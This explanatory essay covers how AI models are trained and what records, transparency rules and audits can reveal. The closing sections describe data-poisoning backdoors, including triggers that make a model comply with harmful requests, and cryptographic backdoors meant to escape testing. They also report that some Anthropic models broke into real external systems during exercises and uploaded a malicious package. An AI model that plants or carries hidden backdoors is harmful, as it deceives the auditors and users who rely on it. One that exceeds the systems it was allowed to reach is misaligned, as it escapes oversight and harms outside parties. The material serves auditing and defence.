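# Recording and reproducing how an AI model was trained, and the risks of manual intervention and randomness

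## How a model is trained, and where people and chance enter

In training, a computer sets an AI model's internal numbers, called weights. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A large one has billions of weights. People write a training procedure, collect text for it and start it, but the procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the predictions improve. A training run is one execution of that procedure, from starting weights to final weights.

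A model's finished weights contain no readable account of how it was trained. Only records kept by the developers can show which text was used in training, which settings people changed partway through, and how many other versions they discarded.

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published data, code, logs and intermediate versions along with the final weights. The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process, which took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs) for the first 32-billion-weight model that reasons step by step.

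### Collecting and filtering the text

The team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held 252.6 billion documents in total. Filters removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, repetitive pages and pages not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies reduced this to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages from the remaining pages and left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the original collection. The team then added academic papers, computer code and some smaller sources, and drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of it web text.

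The team decided what counted as a good page by choosing the examples used to train a small quality classifier. These included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations written for a question-and-answer forum. The classifier then scored every web page, giving high scores to pages that resembled the examples. The team could repeat the best pages up to seven times in the training mix, and it dropped low-scoring pages.

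To find a good balance of topics, the team trained many tiny models, each on a mix with randomly drawn proportions, and fitted a formula to their test results. Different draws could have led to a somewhat different balance. Chance also affected which documents went into the mix, because they were sampled from the larger pool.

### Starting weights and seeds

Before training starts, people choose the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. In Olmo 3, for instance, three of every four layers take input from only the latest 4,096 tokens, which reduces the resources needed to run the model.

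Developers start the weights at small random numbers. If all the weights in a layer began equal, they would receive the same adjustment at every step and could never develop different functions.

A computer produces such numbers with a random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but is determined entirely by one starting number, the seed. The seed can also govern the order of the data. According to *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, loading data with the same seed, data files and mixing proportions gives the same batch in every run. Recording the seed therefore makes part of the randomness in training repeatable, though floating-point rounding can still make two runs diverge.

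### One small update

The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. A number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69.

The basic method for lowering it is stochastic gradient descent:

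$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_i)$$

Here θ_t is the full list of weights after t updates. The x_i are the examples in the current batch, which is the portion of data used for one update, and B is the number of examples in the batch. The loss on one example is ℓ. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Averaging these gradients over the batch gives g_t. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the minus sign makes the step go toward lower loss. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of the batch.

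A model with two weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Let it predict a number y from a number x by the formula wx + b, starting from w = 1 and b = 0, and let the loss be half the squared error. The batch holds two examples:

- For x = 1 the right answer is 5. The model predicts 1, an error of −4.
- For x = 2 the right answer is 4. The model predicts 2, an error of −2.

The average loss is (8 + 2)/2 = 5. The gradient for w is the average of error times x, or (−4 − 4)/2 = −4. The gradient for b is the average error, −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are w = 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and b = 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. The predictions become 1.7 and 3.1, and the average loss falls from 5 to about 2.93.

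The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example it is √(16 + 9) = 5. Engineers watch it during a run because a sudden rise can signal trouble. They also watch for loss spikes, which are abrupt upward jumps in the loss. Too high a learning rate can cause a spike. With a rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the same update would overshoot to w = 5 and b = 3, raising the loss from 5 to 22.5. Going back to an earlier point and changing something after a spike is a manual intervention, a change that someone decides on after seeing results.

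The order of the data also affects the final model, even when the data, the starting point and the rule are the same. Suppose the computer takes the two examples one at a time, at the original rate of 0.1. If the example with x = 1 comes first, the weights end at w = 1.56 and b = 0.48. In the opposite order, they end at w = 1.74 and b = 0.54.

### More than a million updates

Olmo 3's smaller model went through 1,413,814 updates in pretraining and the larger one 656,000, according to the list of saved versions in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). The smaller model processed about 4 million tokens per update and the larger about 8 million. Most practical runs use a refinement of the basic rule, such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run at one point, which lets engineers resume after a crash. For training to continue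 properly, the checkpoint must include the running averages (the optimizer state) as well as the weights. The 32-billion-weight pretraining run lasted about six weeks and had to recover from crashes.

Learning rate and batch size are hyperparameters, settings of the training procedure that people choose and that the updates do not change. Older guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of the learning process*, found no clear consensus on how to choose them. Developers used their software's default values, copied values from the literature, relied on experience or used trial and error. Some treated the choice as a learning problem of its own. Developers still used trial and error in 2025. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory for the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, is less developed, so they had to run multiple experiments to find good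 settings.

In pretraining, the team raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 updates to a peak of 0.0003 for the smaller model and 0.0006 for the larger, then lowered it along a smooth curve. They stretched the second half of the smaller model's curve so the run would cover the data mix once. They stopped the larger model's run at 5.5 trillion tokens, before the curve reached its planned end. A record that gave only the peak learning rates would omit both changes.

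After pretraining came midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The team ran this stage twice for the 32-billion-weight model with different seeds, which shows the effect of chance. One run scored 66.8 on the team's group of mathematics tests and 38.4 on code, while the other scored 65.4 and 39.3. The team then decided to average the weights of the two models, and the merged model scored 69.7 on mathematics and 39.7 on code. This merged model went on to the next stage, a short one that taught it to handle longer texts.

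### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A pretrained model continues text and needs further training to answer questions reliably. In supervised fine-tuning, the update rule stays essentially the same, but the data consist of requests with good answers. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained on about 2.25 million of these. Other AI models had written many of the answers by sampling, so chance affected the data before fine-tuning began. In sampling, the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can produce a different answer the next time. For some coding problems, the team generated up to 16 answers each and kept those that passed tests.

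Manual intervention came at the end of the stage. For the larger model, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, compared the results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and then ran "vibe-tests", a series of informal questions, on the best candidates. They kept a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. The team then tuned the model further to prefer a stronger model's answers to those of a much weaker one.

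In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers rather than by copying example answers. It writes several answers to a request, and a grader (a program or another model) gives each one a score, called the reward. Olmo 3's procedure then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If one answer out of four gets 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so the good answer ends up with +0.75 and each of the others with −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the good answer more probable and those of the others less probable. If all four answers get the same reward, the model can't learn anything from comparing them, so the procedure drops the group.

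People decide what the grader rewards. For mathematics, Olmo 3's grader compared the final answer with a reference. For code, it ran test cases, and the team tried both partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring. For general conversation, another language model gave a score between 0 and 1. Random sampling again determined which answers the model produced and the grader scored, and the model can learn only from those answers.

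People also decide when to stop training. The first release of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model had 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The team then continued the best run for another 21 days, to 2,300 steps, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team stopped because computing power was limited, although performance had not yet levelled off.

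### Testing and release

Testing continues throughout development because the team uses the scores to choose data, settings and checkpoints. It took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while the team worked out the later stages on the smaller model. The team also chose which tests to use, and dropped some yes/no benchmarks because models tended to swing between giving mostly one answer and mostly the other. It deliberately did not run four benchmarks on Olmo 3 before release, to guard against tuning the model to the tests.

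Chance also affects test scores, because a reasoning model samples its answers. Ettinger and colleagues ran their tests three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation between repeats averaged 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Between the two releases of the reasoning model, the GPQA score fell from 58.1 to 56.7. That drop is smaller than the average standard deviation, so it is weak evidence that the model got worse.

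### Three questions about a model's making

Anyone judging a model made this way can ask what the developers did, whether anyone could repeat it, and whether an outsider could check it.

Even the first question is hard to answer from a published paper. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by a company that trains open models, says that research reports show what worked but leave out the loss spikes, the debugging and many of the decisions. The company restarted one of its own runs after a trillion tokens. Researchers have begun to measure what developers disclose. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits the documentation of 41 models from 17 families against 24 indicators, but it covers only pretraining, so it excludes much of the choosing and merging described above.

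Some developers release the materials needed to repeat their training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major stage, together with code, settings and data mixtures, so that others can reproduce and audit the model. A repeated run can be judged by whether it performs similarly or, much more strictly, by whether it produces identical weights. When the Olmo team reran reinforcement learning for their smaller model on faster software, they reported similar performance.

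An outsider could in principle check a published account by repeating the whole run. For the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, that would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the experiments that led to the recipe. Even then, the outsider would start from the team's released data mix, which Ettinger and colleagues describe as a reconstruction of what the runs sampled.

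## What process transparency means and what the rules require

*AI in Financial Services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021), a study that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, divides information about an AI system into two categories. System logic information concerns how the system turns inputs into outputs. Process information concerns everything else about its design, development and deployment, such as where the data came from, how the developers tested the system and who was accountable for it. Process transparency, as the study defines it, means that people with an interest in the system have access to process information.

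Their example of system logic is a simple formula for a credit score:

$$Y = 200 + 0.5X$$

Here X is the applicant's weekly income in pounds and Y is the score. Anyone can work out that an applicant needs £800 a week to score 600. But the formula doesn't show where the 0.5 came from. An analyst may have fitted it to the repayment records of a million borrowers, or may have tried fifty formulas on a few hundred borrowers and kept the one with the best results. Someone deciding whether to rely on the score would want to know which, and would have to look outside the formula to find out.

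Ostmann and Dorobantu call transparency internal when people inside the firm that uses the system have the information, and external when customers, regulators, academics or the public have it. For example, a developer's engineers may have every log of a training run, while a regulator has a summary and the public has a blog post. Ostmann and Dorobantu also distinguish making sure that a system is trustworthy from demonstrating this to others. A record kept inside the firm can help its engineers fix the system, but it gives outsiders no grounds for trusting the system.

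The two categories overlap a little. Ostmann and Dorobantu list source code and other formal representations of a system under process information, but an expert would also read them to work out the system's logic. A language model's weights are part of its formal representation, so a developer who publishes them has arguably disclosed some process information. But someone who downloads the weights still can't find out which web pages the filters removed or how many runs the team abandoned.

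### Nine phases and four levels

Ostmann and Dorobantu arrange process information in a grid whose columns are nine phases in the life of a system. The five design and development phases are defining the problem, specifying requirements, acquiring and preparing data, building the system, and validating it. The four deployment phases are integrating the system into the business, operating it, monitoring it, and updating or retiring it.

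The rows are four levels of information, ordered from concrete to abstract. To illustrate all four, suppose the loss spikes three weeks into a training run, and an engineer goes back to an earlier checkpoint and halves the learning rate.

- Substantive information is the content of the activity. Here it includes the update at which the learning rate changed and the old and new values.
- Procedural information concerns how people carried the activity out. It would cover which measurements the team looked at after the spike, and whether it tried other remedies first.
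- Governance information concerns accountability and oversight. It would include who had the authority to change the run and who reviewed the decision.
- Information on adherence to norms and standards concerns compliance with a rule. The developer might have a written policy that two people must approve any change to a run, and the record would show whether they did.

The grid has 36 cells and is useful mainly for finding the empty ones. A technical report on a language model typically contains much substantive information about the data and how the model was built, but little about governance.

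The breakdown into phases is also coarse for this purpose. Ostmann and Dorobantu had the models of financial firms in mind, especially ones trained on labelled examples. Almost everything that happened to Olmo 3 after its developers had collected the text (pretraining, midtraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the averaging of checkpoints) falls into the building phase. The choice of architecture, made before the run, goes in the same column as an emergency change made in the run's third week. Ostmann and Dorobantu present the phases as illustrative and note that they need not occur in sequence, so an auditor of a language model can reasonably split the building phase into stages.

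### How it differs from interpretability and other kinds of transparency

Several other ideas have names similar to process transparency. The two-weight model from the previous section is simple enough to illustrate how they differ. It predicts y as wx + b, and one update changed w from 1 to 1.4 and b from 0 to 0.3.

Interpretability means understanding how a model produces its outputs, so it belongs with system logic. The small model is trivial to interpret because the program multiplies x by 1.4 and adds 0.3. A large model is very hard to interpret, however good the records are. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for certifying machine learning, points out that someone could in principle trace and repeat every numerical operation in a model, and even in its training, without being able to interpret the result.

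Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* uses the term "algorithmic transparency" for knowing how a learning procedure behaves in general. For the two-weight model, a mathematician can prove that gradient descent with small enough steps will approach w = −1 and b = 6, the line through both examples, from any starting point. Lipton complained that deep learning has no such guarantee. Because algorithmic transparency concerns every possible run of a procedure, a developer can lack it and still keep excellent records of the run that took place.

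Those records support run transparency, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel described in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* as knowing what happened in one execution of a program, including the data and the hardware. When the computer took the two examples one at a time, their order determined whether the small model ended at w = 1.56 or w = 1.74. A log would show which order the computer used, but the theory of gradient descent would not. Run transparency is the closest of these ideas to process transparency, and a training record has to provide it. It is narrower, though, because it covers only one execution. It leaves out the other runs that the developers discarded and the reasons for choosing the data.

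AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used a confusingly similar term, training process transparency, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He meant understanding what a model is learning while it trains, such as when and why a particular feature emerges. In a simple example from the small model, the slope w first rises from 1 to 1.4, although the line that fits both examples slopes downward. Both predictions start too low, so the first update raises w along with everything else, and the model learns the downward slope only later.

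As an example from real models, Hubinger cites the finding by Olsson and colleagues that language models change abruptly early in training, when they develop components that complete repeated patterns. If "A B" has already appeared in the text and "A" comes up again, these components favour "B". Saved checkpoints let researchers look for such changes. But Hubinger argues that researchers can't understand how a model changes unless they can understand it at a single point in training, so his kind of transparency depends on progress in interpretability. Developers can provide process transparency today, without that progress, by keeping and sharing records.

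### Three cases that test the definition

Suppose a developer publishes a complete recipe, with data, code and settings, but no log of the run. This is process transparency under Ostmann and Dorobantu's definition, because outsiders can access a lot of information about the process. The recipe may be all another team needs to train a similar model, but it leaves a serious gap for an auditor of this model because it describes what the developers planned, which may differ from what they did. For instance, Olmo 3's original learning-rate schedules would misdescribe both pretraining runs, since the team departed from them partway.

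A second developer might log every setting, seed and checkpoint but not the reasons for changes. An auditor could find the exact update at which somebody halved the learning rate, but the numbers in the log could be identical whether they did it because the loss had spiked or because it improved a poor score on a mathematics benchmark. In the second case, the developers had started tuning the run to that benchmark, so the model's final score on it deserves less weight.

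*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls for records of the human steps in an automated system as well as the technical ones, so by its standard this log would be incomplete. The paper draws on English administrative law, in which courts review how a public body reached a decision. It uses the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which the people responsible don't think to record the organisational part because they don't realise it matters. It also warns that an incomplete record showing a problem can mislead by suggesting that the fault lies in the wrong place. For example, an auditor who finds strange behaviour right after a logged change of learning rate will naturally blame that change, even if the real cause was a batch of data that someone replaced by hand the same afternoon without recording it.

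More logging is not enough to make training transparent. Cobbe and colleagues describe how too much information, or information in an inaccessible form, can hide what matters. They call this strategic opacity when an organisation does it on purpose and inadvertent opacity when it has not considered what its readers need. For example, a developer could give an auditor several terabytes of raw measurements without helping them.

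In the third case, the developer publishes a clearly organised log with reasons, but nobody outside can check it. The definition helps least here because it requires access to information but does not address whether the information is true. Ostmann and Dorobantu treat verification separately. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a teaching page that follows their report, lists the options for verification: firms can declare their own compliance, independent bodies can certify it, auditors can examine the details, and software can generate audit trails automatically. The page describes self-declaration as the current practice.

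An uncheckable log still has some value because it commits the developer to a specific account, which a leaked document or a former employee might later contradict. But a dishonest developer could publish a log that looks the same as an honest developer's.

The definition therefore works best when it specifies what someone needs to know and who that person is. For example, we can usefully ask whether a regulator can find out why the developers changed the reward in March and check the answer, but asking only whether the model is transparent has no useful answer.

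### What a training record contains

A training record is the stored evidence of how a model was made. The table lists its main parts and the question each one lets an auditor answer.

| Item | What it contains | Question for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, filters, the final mix and the order in which the run used it | Did the developers train on the test questions, or on text they had no right to use? |
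| Code | The exact version of the training program and of the software libraries under it | Is the published procedure the one that ran? |
| Settings | Hyperparameters, schedules, hardware layout, and the grader used in reinforcement learning | What was the run supposed to do at each step, and what did it reward? |
| Seeds | The starting numbers for the initial weights, the data order and the sampling of answers | Which of the chance outcomes could someone repeat? |
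| Checkpoints | Saved weights and optimizer state from points along the run | When did a behaviour first appear? Does recomputing a stretch of the run give the published result? |
| Interventions | Each manual change, with its time, its author, and the values before and after | Where did the run depart from the plan? |
| Reasons | The evidence and arguments behind each choice, including test scores that people had seen | Did the developers make choices using the same tests they now report? |
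| Abandoned runs | Runs and candidate models that the team discarded, with their scores | Out of how many attempts did this model come? |

Some of these items are of little use alone. A seed determines a sequence of random numbers only for a particular generator, so an auditor needs the code version too. A list of interventions without reasons results in the second case above.

Software can produce much of the record automatically, including settings, seeds and measurements such as the loss, but someone has to write down the reasons for decisions, preferably at the time. A reason written six months later, after the result is known, is weaker evidence of what people were thinking. Records of abandoned runs are also easy to lose, since a team has little incentive to organize them.

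Checkpoints take the most space after the data. A full checkpoint stores each weight and Adam's two running averages for it, so a model with 32 billion weights needs 96 billion numbers, or 384 gigabytes at four bytes each. Saving one this size every 1,000 updates over the larger Olmo 3 model's 656,000 pretraining updates would take about 252 terabytes. Developers therefore have an incentive to delete most checkpoints, and an auditor can recompute the run only from those that remain.

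Few readers need the whole record. Ostmann and Dorobantu suggest that the detail should fit the purpose: someone validating a system will probably need its full statement of requirements, while a customer who wants to know that the firm followed proper procedures needs a shorter account in plain language. Developers also have reasons to keep parts of a record from the public, because training data may contain personal information and a detailed log is commercially valuable. An auditor could see the unpublished material under a confidentiality agreement.

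### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 29 concern the computing power behind the model and the acquisition, processing and properties of its data, though the index doesn't measure training records as such. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 out of 100. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

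Scores varied widely between companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank and have little incentive to do more. IBM's score is some evidence that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, although companies that sell mainly to other firms, as IBM does, tended to score higher.

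Training data and computing power were among the topics the companies disclosed least about. Most companies published many test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so an evaluator can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

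Releasing weights was a poor guide to how much else a company disclosed. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40.69 doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the Index's web page, explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and assessed some companies for the first time. The way information is collected also affects the score. In 2024 every company submitted a report, and many used it to publish things they had not disclosed before. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, and those that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

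Some companies clearly disclosed less, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained among the top scorers. Six companies scored lower than the year before, with drops ranging from 2 points at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. The drops would probably have been more similar if the tougher indicators were the only cause.

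A model card is a short document that developers publish alongside a model, with sections such as its intended use and test results. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) used 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks to list 43 things that model documentation should cover. They then checked ten cards against the list, five that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending on the Hugging Face platform in early 2025. Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 items, and the five trending ones covered 11.

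All ten cards had some information on the quality of the data, the training or the results. None explained where, how and when the developers had obtained and processed the training data, or described measures to make the model auditable. The guidelines call for proper logs of changes to the model or its data, such as a repository that keeps every version. The cards gave version numbers and modification dates.

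The sample was small, at ten cards, and all of them referred readers to further documents, some of which may contain what the cards lack. Still, half of the cards came from a list of good examples. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may treat cards as marketing material, which would fit what the cards include.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two lists of technical documentation that cover training. Annex IV applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Annex XI applies to general-purpose models, including large language models.

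As adopted, Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe the methods and steps of its development, including any use of pre-trained systems from other companies. The provider must explain the key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. It must also document where the training data came from, how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data, and what computing resources it used. Test reports must be dated and signed by the people responsible, and the documentation must cover relevant changes to the system over its lifetime.

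Of the items in the table above, the annex requires providers to describe the data, the settings and a good part of the reasons. It doesn't require them to keep seeds or intermediate checkpoints, list abandoned runs, or show that training again would give a similar model. The Act's separate duty to keep automatic logs covers events while the system operates, not its training.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026.

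One reason the European Union gives in the amendment is the late arrival of technical standards, which are supposed to provide practical ways of complying. Without them, a provider has to judge for itself how detailed a description must be, and it has little to enter in the bottom row of Ostmann and Dorobantu's grid, which covers adherence to standards.

The duties for general-purpose models began earlier, on 2 August 2025. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, records that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. Annex XI requires a provider to document the design of the training process, including the methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. The provider must also give the type and origin of the data, how it filtered them, the amount of computation, the training time and the known or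 estimated energy use.

This information goes to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities when they request it. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training. In Ostmann and Dorobantu's terms, the Act creates external transparency, but mostly for regulators.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns these duties into a form that companies can fill in. Signing the code is voluntary. The Model Documentation Form has fields for the main stages of training and the rationale for key decisions, and signatories undertake to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. A regulator could later see from these what a company had claimed at the time. But a general account of the main stages needn't mention that someone rolled back the run and skipped some of the data.

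In an early comparison, Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on the Index than those that hadn't. Most of the difference came from matters after release, such as usage policies, rather than from how the companies trained their models.

Annexes IV and XI and the code all call for descriptions, but none requires the training run to be reproducible. A provider could satisfy them with a truthful, well-written document about a run that nobody, including the provider, could repeat. This is partly reasonable, because repeating a large run costs millions of dollars and most of a regulator's questions about data or design can be answered without it. But descriptions are hard to check, because a false one can look as complete as a true one.

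American state law has mostly taken a different approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and, for the largest developers, summaries of risk assessments. The act doesn't require developers to describe the training run.

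### Bank guidance and a certification scheme

Banks have worked with rules on model documentation for much longer. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued joint guidance on model risk, the harm that can result from a faulty or misused model. The guidance, known in the industry by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, asked banks to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and what its limitations and key assumptions are. This is a request for description, but a fairly tough one, because a document falls short if such a reader can't understand the model from it.

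The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that on 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7, which writers on AI governance have often held up as an example to follow. The new guidance still covers model development, validation and governance, and it expects validation to examine whether a model is conceptually sound.

The replacement is a weaker basis for training records in two ways. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are new and changing quickly. A bank that fine-tunes a language model to deal with borrowers therefore gets no guidance from this document on how to develop and validate it, although it would for a traditional model of those borrowers'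 loan defaults. The OCC reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

Winter and colleagues proposed a private certification scheme that requires reproducibility. They wrote the proposal for TÜV AUSTRIA, a company that inspects and certifies products, together with researchers at the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. They considered requiring developers to reproduce the exact model but decided against it. To get the same final weights, a developer would have to fix the random seeds and account for numerical rounding errors, which they thought unnecessary for most certification.

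They ask instead for a clear and correct implementation of the learning algorithm that produces models with a minimum performance "in a statistically significant fashion". This is a form of statistical reproducibility, and it demands more than any of the legal texts above. A developer who got one good model out of twenty attempts could describe that model truthfully under Annex IV, but would have trouble showing that the procedure reliably produces equally good models.

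When the scheme appeared in 2021, it covered only low-risk applications that learn from labelled examples, where retraining is often cheap enough to repeat many times. Most certifiers could not afford even five full repetitions for a language model whose training occupies a thousand processors for weeks.

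## Whether testing the finished model can replace a record of its making

Keeping a training record costs storage and staff time, and sharing it means giving up some secrecy. Developers who object to this can point out that anyone with access to the finished model can test it directly. The argument for keeping records anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests sample only a small part of a model's behaviour.
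2. Some properties escape both tests and inspection of the weights.
3. The training record contains evidence about those properties.
4. So an evaluator with the record can know things that an evaluator without it can't.

Most people would agree that tests of a finished model are incomplete. It is less clear how much they miss, or whether a record of the training would reveal it, since some faults leave no visible trace in the record either.

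### What tests can cover

A language model accepts any text as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible requests of just 20 tokens, so testers can only take a sample. If the model properly handles 3,000 requests drawn at random from those that users send, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests. A service that answers 10 million requests a day could still fail on 10,000 of them. The estimate also applies only to requests like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover a phrase that no ordinary user types or a situation that nobody thought to construct.

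Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, missed a situation of this sort. Several of its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed that the models could misbehave this severely. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The company has since added such tests, but expects other gaps remain.

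A record of how a model was trained can help an evaluator, who has seen only some of the model's behaviour, predict the rest. The history doesn't make a good model any worse, since two models with the same weights will behave the same way under the same conditions. But it can reveal problems that testing misses. OpenAI gives the example of a medical classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of features of the disease. It looks correct as long as the images come from the same hospitals. An evaluator with only the test scores would have no reason to expect trouble at a new hospital, but the training data could show that one hospital had supplied most of the sick patients.

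### Backdoors planted through the data

Testers are especially likely to miss a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, that is, adding documents written to create the backdoor. Much training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text. That would protect large models, because they train on so much text. To control 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens, for example, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens.

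Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents was enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger string. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write normally until the trigger appeared.

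The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it failed with 100. For the models with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

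In a further experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Similar-looking strings did not cause the switch, so a tester would have to find the exact trigger. More training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had spread the poisoned examples. It's therefore uncertain how well a backdoor from pretraining would survive everything a commercial model goes through afterwards. The pretraining experiments also used models of no more than 13 billion weights and fairly harmless target behaviours. In fine-tuning, however, Souly and colleagues taught a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

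An auditor who has the training text could look for a backdoor trigger by searching for an odd string that keeps appearing just before nonsense. Without the text, the auditor would have to try inputs or analyse the weights.

Testing the finished model may be enough to find some backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with enough examples of the same kind can reconstruct it. Training on the poisoned examples in effect teaches the model a rule that separates triggers from all other inputs. If the attacker's procedure can learn this rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Consistent with the proof, experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights found no setting that produced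 a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

But the proof depends on the defender already having examples of triggers, and Kaneko points out that full access to the weights doesn't provide them. The training record might provide them if the auditor can identify the attacker's poisoned documents in it.

### Backdoors planted through random numbers

Someone who runs the training can tamper with a model in more ways than someone who can only publish web pages. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept aside. A dishonest company could still build in a way to get any loan approved, such as changing the last few digits of the requested amount. It could then sell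 this service to applicants.

One of their two methods uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to a finished model that checks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of the input. If it finds one, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as before. As long as nobody can forge signatures efficiently, a tester who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of finding even one on which the altered model differs from the original, so more testing won't help. Someone who can read the weights, however, might notice the added component.

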